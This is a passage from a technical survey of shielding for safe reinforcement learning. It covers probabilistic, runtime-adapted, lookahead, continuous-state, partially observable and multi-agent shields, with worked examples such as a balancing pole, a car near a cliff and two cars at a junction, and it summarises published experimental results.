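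The designers therefore have to add an assumption. They may already know which transitions are possible, for instance because the drone can move only to neighbouring cells, and use the samples only to estimate how likely each one is. Or they may assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$. If the lower limits for the observed transitions add up to more than $1 - p_{\min}$, less than $p_{\min}$ of the probability remains, so no other transition is possible.

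Suppose $p_{\min}$ is 0.01 and an action has led to the same state in every sample. With $\tau = 0.05$, the designers can rule out any other outcome after 368 samples. If $p_{\min}$ is one in a million, they need about 3.7 million samples. They cannot get $p_{\min}$ from the same data, because a rarer transition would probably not have appeared in them.

With either assumption, designers can set $p = 0$ and recover something close to the classical guarantee. If they know which transitions are possible, the guarantee is absolute and they don't need the samples. If they infer the transitions from $p_{\min}$, the agent never reaches a bad state as long as the inference is correct, which holds with the chosen confidence.

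### Requirements that change while the agent is running

Sometimes the designers know how the agent moves but not what it will have to avoid. Corsi and colleagues consider a robot that explores unknown terrain and sees obstacles only when they are close. Each new obstacle adds a safety requirement, and computing a new shield from scratch takes time. Preparing a shield in advance for every arrangement of obstacles is impossible, because 400 grid cells in view allow $2^{400}$ arrangements.

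They prepare one shield for each cell instead, as if that cell contained the only obstacle. While the robot is moving, their program combines the shields for the obstacles in view and allows only actions that all of these shields allow. This can leave a state with no allowed action, for example if one obstacle rules out turning left and another rules out everything else. The program then treats that state as dangerous and works backwards from it, as in the computation of the winning region. This is faster than starting from scratch because the program can skip moves that the individual shields already forbid.

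The method depends on each shield being maximally permissive. Suppose a robot must choose between a left, a middle and a right corridor, and one obstacle blocks the left corridor while another blocks the right. The maximally permissive shield for the first obstacle allows the middle and right corridors, and the one for the second allows the left and middle corridors, so together they allow only the middle one. If the first shield allowed only the right corridor and the second only the left, each would still avoid its own obstacle, but together they would allow nothing, even though the middle corridor is free. Corsi and colleagues prove that combining maximally permissive shields never rules out an action that the combined requirement permits.

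Even a correct new shield cannot keep a robot safe if the robot is already outside the shield's winning region. For example, a car moving at speed 3 can stop before a cliff four cells away, but not before a wall that suddenly comes into view three cells ahead. Corsi and colleagues prevent this by treating everything the robot cannot see as an obstacle, so each shield keeps the robot within the area that was visible when the shield was computed. If the next shield has no safe action for the robot's current state, the robot keeps using the old shield until a new one has a safe action. Corsi and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in a state covered by the first shield never hits an obstacle and always has an allowed action.

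In simulations with a small vehicle, combining shields took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing each shield from scratch. A few seconds is long for a vehicle whose model has a time step of a tenth of a second. The old shield could keep the vehicle safe during the computation, since it stays valid until the obstacles move. The vehicle sometimes got stuck.

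The proof assumes that all obstacles are stationary. If a person walks into the visible area, the model lacks a behaviour that the real environment has, and neither the old shield nor the new one guarantees that the robot will avoid the person.

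## Continuous, partly hidden and multi-agent systems

The safety proof works for any set of harmless states where the agent starts in the set, every state in it has an allowed action, and no allowed action can lead out of it. Maximal permissiveness also requires the set to be the largest of its kind. The backward algorithm finds the largest set, but only for a finite model of moderate size whose current state the shield can read. Many real systems are too large, have continuous states, hide part of their state, or contain several agents that act separately.

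### Models too large to solve in advance

Designers can shrink a model by leaving out features that don't matter for safety. If a feature affects neither which states are bad nor how the other features can change, removing it leaves the shield just as safe and exactly as permissive. For a drone on a 20×20 grid with 400 possible destinations, dropping the destination cuts the model from 160,000 states to 400.

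If a weak battery prevents the drone from flying against the wind, a model that leaves out the battery level has to allow for a weak battery at all times. The shield is then still safe but stricter than necessary.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) postpones the computation until the agent is running. In its example, a service robot in a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the end. While it travels, a program works out how risky each possible turn will be, for all the positions that other moving agents might have reached by then. The program examines only situations that are about to arise and looks only a fixed number of steps $k$ beyond them. The computation has no guaranteed time limit, so the method suits only agents that can safely wait.

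A shield with a finite horizon no longer guarantees safety, as in the example of the car heading for the cliff. A $k$-step lookahead check with zero risk tolerance rejects an action only if it can lead to a state of rank $k-1$ or less, from which the environment can force a bad state within the remaining $k-1$ steps. The check preserves maximal permissiveness because it never rejects an action that the classical shield would allow, so every safe policy passes unchanged. But it also lets the agent enter dangerous states of higher rank, from which it may later reach a state where the check rejects every action.

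Nothing is lost if $k$ is greater than the highest rank in the model. Three steps are enough for the water tank, where the highest rank is 2, and five steps are enough for the car on a dry road with a top speed of 5. Designers who cannot run the backward algorithm must find this number another way, for example from the longest time the car could need to stop. As a rule of thumb, Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decisions. They also tolerate some risk relative to the safest action, so that at least one action always remains available.

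They tested the method on a two-player version of the game *Snake*. Shielded agents did better than unshielded ones during training in every setting. But in most experiments, the policies they learned were less safe than those of unshielded agents, even when the shield had penalised every blocked action. This is further evidence that a shield must stay on after training.

Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, had no model available and used lookahead with only the emulator that runs the games. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games, such as "the duck avoids cars" in *Freeway*, and checked six trained agents against them. Twenty-four of the properties were not satisfied by any agent. Some agents met demanding properties like "don't die", but many broke rules that need no foresight, such as not walking out of bounds.

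Before each move, the shield plays out the possible continuations for a limited number of steps, then takes the agent's preferred action among those it has found safe. With this shield, all six agents satisfied all the properties that need little foresight. The shield also eliminated the remaining violations of some difficult properties that an agent had already satisfied in most runs, but other difficult properties were still not satisfied. This would be expected with a short horizon, which is enough to detect a car about to hit the duck but not a trap that closes much later.

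### Continuous states

Speeds, angles and positions are real numbers, so a model of a robot usually has infinitely many states. Control engineers call a set of states control invariant if the agent can always stay in it. The union of such sets is again control invariant, so the harmless states contain a largest control invariant set. This set is the winning region, but it is difficult to compute.

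Suppose a motor balances a pole. The tilt $x$ doubles in each step, and the motor can correct it by up to one degree:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t, \qquad -1 \leq u_t \leq 1.$$

The pole counts as fallen once it tilts by more than 2 degrees either way. The algorithm works backwards from this limit. The first round keeps tilts of up to 1.5 degrees, because anything larger exceeds 2 degrees in the next step whatever the motor does. The second round keeps tilts of up to 1.25 degrees, the third up to 1.125, and the $i$-th up to $1 + 2^{-i}$. These limits approach 1 degree but never reach it, so the algorithm runs forever.

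Stopping early leaves the set too large for the agent to stay in, which is the same failure as with bounded lookahead. After three rounds, the set still contains a tilt of 1.125 degrees, from which the pole tilts to 1.25, 1.5, 2 and then 3 degrees even with full correction.

A set that is too small still gives a safe shield, but one that blocks more actions than it needs to. For any limit $c$ of at most 1 degree, full correction brings a tilt of $c$ to at most $2c-1$ (or to zero), which is no more than $c$. The agent can therefore keep the tilt within, for example, 0.5 degrees forever, and a shield built on that set satisfies all three conditions of the proof. However, at a tilt of 0.5 degrees this shield forbids a correction of only 0.2 degrees because it would lead to a tilt of 0.8 degrees, even though the motor could easily recover from there.

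Even a shield built from the exact winning region may not be maximally permissive in the earlier sense. Suppose a drone hovers one metre from a wall, and a single gust pushes it towards the wall by a distance drawn uniformly from zero to one metre. An opponent could choose exactly one metre, so a classical shield forbids hovering there. But a push of exactly one metre has probability zero, so the shield would interfere with a zero-risk policy. This cannot happen in a finite MDP, because every outcome an opponent could choose has positive probability.

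One way to get a finite model is to use a grid, as in the shields by Corsi and colleagues described earlier. For the pole, cells 0.4 degrees wide give a winning region of up to 0.8 degrees, and cells 0.08 degrees wide extend it to 0.96 degrees. But the number of cells rises steeply with the number of variables. With 50 cells per variable, a model with two variables has 2,500 cells and a model with six has more than 15 billion.

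Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* that Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, the standard method for computing the region without a grid, also needs exponentially more computation as variables are added. They instead start from a small invariant set and a simple backup controller that can keep the system there. The shield accepts the agent's action if the backup controller could then return the system to this set within a fixed number of steps, without passing through a bad state.

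The car shows why a finite lookahead is enough. Suppose the small set contains only states where the car is stationary, and the backup controller always brakes. If recovery may take two braking steps, the car can travel at a speed of up to 2 wherever it has room to stop, and with four steps it can reach a speed of 4. When the agent proposes an action that fails the test, the shield carries out the braking plan it checked one step earlier, so it always has a safe action. Allowing a longer recovery makes the shield more permissive, and the computation needed for the check grows roughly in proportion. Goodall and Belardinelli apply the idea to systems with unknown dynamics, where they can guarantee safety only with high probability.

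In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) focus on the requirement that a shield always allow at least one action. They write the rules in a temporal logic with real numbers. Before the robot runs, a program checks whether every possible observation leaves at least one action that satisfies all the rules. If any observation leaves none, the designers have to change the rules. While the robot runs, the shield replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

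One of their rules forbids a robot to return to a region within a certain number of steps, so that it doesn't drive in circles. Under such rules about the past, a robot in a dead end may be unable to turn back without breaking one. These rules can also mean that, in general, no program is guaranteed to finish the check. Kim and colleagues prove that the check always finishes if the current state and action fully determine the next values the rules refer to. This condition excludes random disturbances such as wind.

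The shield was tested on a simulated robot that finds its way without a map by measuring distances to nearby obstacles. Without the shield, the robot reached its target in 98.1% of runs and crashed in 1.2%. The shield guaranteed that the robot would not crash and had little effect on its success rate. Each action sets how far this robot turns and moves, so it carries no momentum, and looking one step ahead is enough to prevent collisions. A shield for a car would also need a rule about stopping distance.

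Another way to handle infinitely many states is to prove a formula for all of them. Könighofer and colleagues credit Fulton and Platzer with the first work of this kind on safe learning. Fulton and Platzer used a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks mathematical proofs. They wrote the safety requirement in differential dynamic logic, which can describe both a controller's decisions and the continuous motion between them.

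A car in continuous time shows what such a proof involves. Let the car be $d$ metres from the cliff at speed $v$, with maximum braking $b$ and maximum acceleration $A$, and let its controller make a decision every $\tau$ seconds. The car can stop in time if $d > v^2/2b$. Accelerating for one period preserves this condition exactly when

$$d > v\tau + \tfrac12 A\tau^2 + \frac{(v+A\tau)^2}{2b}.$$

The first two terms are the distance covered while accelerating, and the last is the stopping distance from the new speed. With $v = 10$ m/s, $b = 5$ m/s², $A = 2$ m/s² and $\tau = 1$ s, the car may accelerate only if the cliff is more than 25.4 metres away, whereas it can brake safely from anywhere beyond 10 metres. The proof covers all speeds and distances without dividing them into a grid, and here the formula describes the exact winning region. For more complicated machines, designers have to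 find an invariant they can prove, which may be smaller than the winning region.

Fulton and Platzer later allowed for uncertainty about the model by proving several models safe in advance and choosing among them as data came in. Könighofer and colleagues object that both methods need a hand-made description of the state, such as a list of positions and speeds. Later researchers partly removed this limitation by training a detector to find the safety-critical objects in images.

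### Hidden state

A shield that cannot read the current state can still keep track of the set $B$ of states the system may be in. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ and then receives the observation $z$. The new set is

$$B' = \{\, s' : s' \in \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } z \text{ is possible in } s' \,\}.$$

$B$ can be unsafe even if every state in it is in the winning region. For example, suppose two rooms look identical, each with a left and a right door. In the first room the left door opens onto a lift shaft, and in the second the right door does. A robot that has to leave through one of the doors can do so safely if it knows which room it is in. If it doesn't know, either door might open onto the shaft, so the shield has to intervene before the robot loses track of which room it is in.

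The safety game must therefore be played on sets of states. An action is safe if every set that can follow it is winning. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) build shields this way in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. As in the classical case, their method requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are. Even 20 states have more than a million subsets, but a solver for logical formulas computed all the shields in their experiments within a few minutes.

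Safety still holds, and so does a form of maximal permissiveness. After an action that can lead to a losing set, any policy that uses the same observations as the shield has a positive risk of reaching a bad state. A shield built on all the winning sets therefore leaves every safe policy of this kind unchanged. It may still block safe actions by an agent with better sensors than the shield, such as a robot that can smell the lift oil and tell the rooms apart.

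Carr and colleagues also require the agent to keep a route to its goal open. Their shield doesn't force the agent to take that route, but they prove that the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying all the allowed actions. For this guarantee, the model must contain exactly the transitions that are possible. An extra transition does no harm to a pure safety shield, but here it could create a route to the goal that exists only in the model.

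They trained agents in six grid worlds, for 5,000 episodes each, with at most one violation per episode. These are the average numbers of violations for a learning algorithm called REINFORCE:

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
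| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Gradual removal worked far better than a sudden switch, but the agents still weren't completely safe. Carr and colleagues recommend it only where an accident is unfortunate but not critical.

The shields also often sped up learning. In a world with obstacles, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps, while the same agent with a shield reached the goal after about 47. In Evade, a world where the agent must get past a moving robot, the shield made little difference to the reward because the collisions it prevented were very unlikely. The agent in Evade can also scan to learn more about where the robot is, which can lead the shield to allow more moves. It did this at one point when the shield had ruled out moving south or east. Giving the agent the set of possible states without a shield helped less and did not make it safe.

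### Delayed observations

Delay is a special case of hidden state. If observations arrive one step late, the shield has only the previous state and the action taken since, so it must allow for every state that could have followed. In the delivery drone's grid, moving north from 3A leads to 3B or, in a gust, to 4B. Until the next observation arrives, the shield has to forbid flying east, because from 4B that leads into the building in 5B. This may be unnecessary if the drone is in 3B.

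With wind, the set of possible states tends to grow with the delay, so the shield becomes stricter. If the delay is too long, no safe action may be left, even in states that would be harmless with prompt observations. Without wind, the delay would not matter, since the last known state and the actions since then would determine the current state. Cano Córdoba extended classical shields to delayed observations and tested them in a grid world and in Carla, a realistic driving simulator.

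### Two cars at a junction

Suppose two cars arrive at a junction at the same moment. Each can go or wait, and they crash if both go. Three of the four combinations are safe:

| | Second car waits | Second car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **First car waits** | Safe | Safe |
| **First car goes** | Safe | Crash |

A central shield that receives both cars' choices can allow all three safe combinations. It treats the cars as a single agent with four actions, so all the earlier results apply. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, note that a unique most permissive shield of this kind always exists.

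Now suppose each car has its own shield, with no communication between them. To leave every safe pair of policies unchanged, the first car's shield must allow it to go, because going is safe when the second car waits. The second car's shield must allow going for the same reason, so both cars may go and crash. As with history mixing, the conflict arises because each shield lacks information about what happens elsewhere, but here it arises even though no risk is tolerated.

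Separate shields can allow only a "rectangle" of combinations, meaning every pairing of an action from one list with an action from the other. The junction has two largest safe rectangles. In one, the first car may go or wait and the second must wait. In the other, the roles are reversed. Neither rectangle contains the other, and their union is not a rectangle, so no division of the permissions is best. With ten cars and room for only one, there are ten such divisions. If the cars have synchronised clocks, their shields can let them go in turn, but there are even more ways to divide the time, and none is best.

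Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same pattern of three safe combinations to explain what is lost when each agent has its own shield. If each shield allows only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, both cars must wait forever, even though the team might do best if the first car went.

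### Dividing up a central shield

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits a central shield into separate shields that need no communication. Adalat and colleagues describe the method as starting from one safe combination of actions, then adding to each agent's list of allowed actions as long as every resulting combination remains safe. At the junction, it could start with both cars waiting and then allow the first car to go as well, but after that it could not allow the second car to go. If it had considered the second car first, it would have allowed that car to go instead.

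In several tasks, agents with these shields did about as well as agents with a central shield. In a later summary, Melcer (2024) reports no collisions in grid worlds, including one where the agents had momentum, compared with thousands during training without a shield. The loss of permissiveness evidently mattered little in these tasks, but it can matter a lot in others, as the junction example shows.

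Computing a central shield requires a model whose size grows exponentially with the number of agents. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute one for a platoon of three cars, two of them controlled by agents. After 12 hours, the computation was less than 3% complete.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) therefore also divides the map among several shields, instead of dividing the permissions. Each shield supervises all the agents within one block of 3×3 cells. In two examples, agents using a standard learning method collided about 207 and 14,419 times without shields and never with them. The unshielded agents earned more reward in the second example.

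Agents can get stuck at the borders between blocks, because neither shield has full information about the other side. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this problem and proposes shields that merge when agents come close and split when they move apart. A short version, *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding*, promises formal safety guarantees. However, Brorholt and colleagues point out that these shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they cannot guarantee safety indefinitely.

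### Promises between agents

Brorholt and colleagues let each agent's shield rely on what the other agents' shields guarantee. In their platoon, each car must keep the gap to the car in front above 0 and below 200 metres. A car can't stop the one behind from hitting it, and after such a collision it can no longer control its own gap, so no shield for that car alone can guarantee the rule. But the shield of the car behind prevents that collision, and when each car's shield can assume this, a shield exists for every car.

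The shields' guarantees must not depend on each other in a circle. If each shield at the junction assumed that the other car would wait, both would let their cars go. The platoon avoids this because each car relies only on the cars behind it, and the last car relies on no other car.

With the permitted gap reduced to 50 metres, a central shield for three cars took 78 minutes to compute, while the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, one shield took 6.5 seconds, and the researchers reused it for all the agents in a platoon of ten cars and observed no violations. Designers have to find suitable promises by hand, and the resulting shields may block combinations that a central shield would allow.

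Adalat and colleagues permit circular promises but check them all together. A "contract" gives each agent a rule to follow, and the rules must jointly imply the safety requirement. A version of the backward algorithm then retains a state only if some rectangle of actions keeps all the agents inside the remaining set. At the junction, "the second car always waits" is a valid contract and lets the first car go. The careless pair of assumptions above would fail the check because it lets both cars go.

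In one of the six test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Ordinary separate shields would have to keep the runner away from the doors, because the holders could walk off at any moment. Under a contract that keeps the holders on their plates, the runner can cross. For the rules tested in this and two other environments, no ordinary separate shields existed.

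No contract is best for every task, so Adalat and colleagues prepare a library of valid contracts and select among them during learning. The agents train under one contract for a number of episodes, then under another, and the system increasingly selects those that bring the team more reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, when all the agents can switch together. In the largest environments, the program examined up to 12,001 contracts and found up to 390 valid.

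Using a library of contracts recovers part of what maximal permissiveness would have provided. If some contract in the library allows the best safe policy, the best return over the whole library equals the best safe return. But the designers have to include that contract, and the learning process is not guaranteed to settle on it.

### Agents that see different things

When each agent also sees only part of the situation, no algorithm can decide in every case whether suitable shields exist, as Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025) recall in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their earlier paper, *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024), therefore searches for shields with a solver for logical formulas. Any shields it finds are safe, but it may miss some that exist. The learned shields of 2025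 need no model, but every agent must see the full state. Their neural network is designed so that each agent always has an allowed action, but that action may be unsafe, so these shields reduce accidents without ruling them out.

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, combine sets of possible states with rectangles of actions. Each agent's shield tracks the states that fit what the agent has seen and allows only actions that are permitted in all of them. If several rectangles are possible, a program picks one with the most combinations of actions. They tested a strict shield and one that was as permissive as the method allows, using agents that moved at random towards their targets on a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles. The strict shield often made agents stay where they were.

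| Agents | Cells visible in each direction | Shield | Collision | No safe action left | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 | Strict | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | None | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

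No agents collided under either shield, but the permissive one often ran out of safe actions when the agents could see little. In those runs the second condition of the safety proof had failed, so the proof no longer ruled out later collisions. The strict shield never ran out of safe actions, because standing still was always possible, but under it the agents hardly ever reached their targets. With two agents that could see two cells in each direction, the permissive shield avoided both problems.
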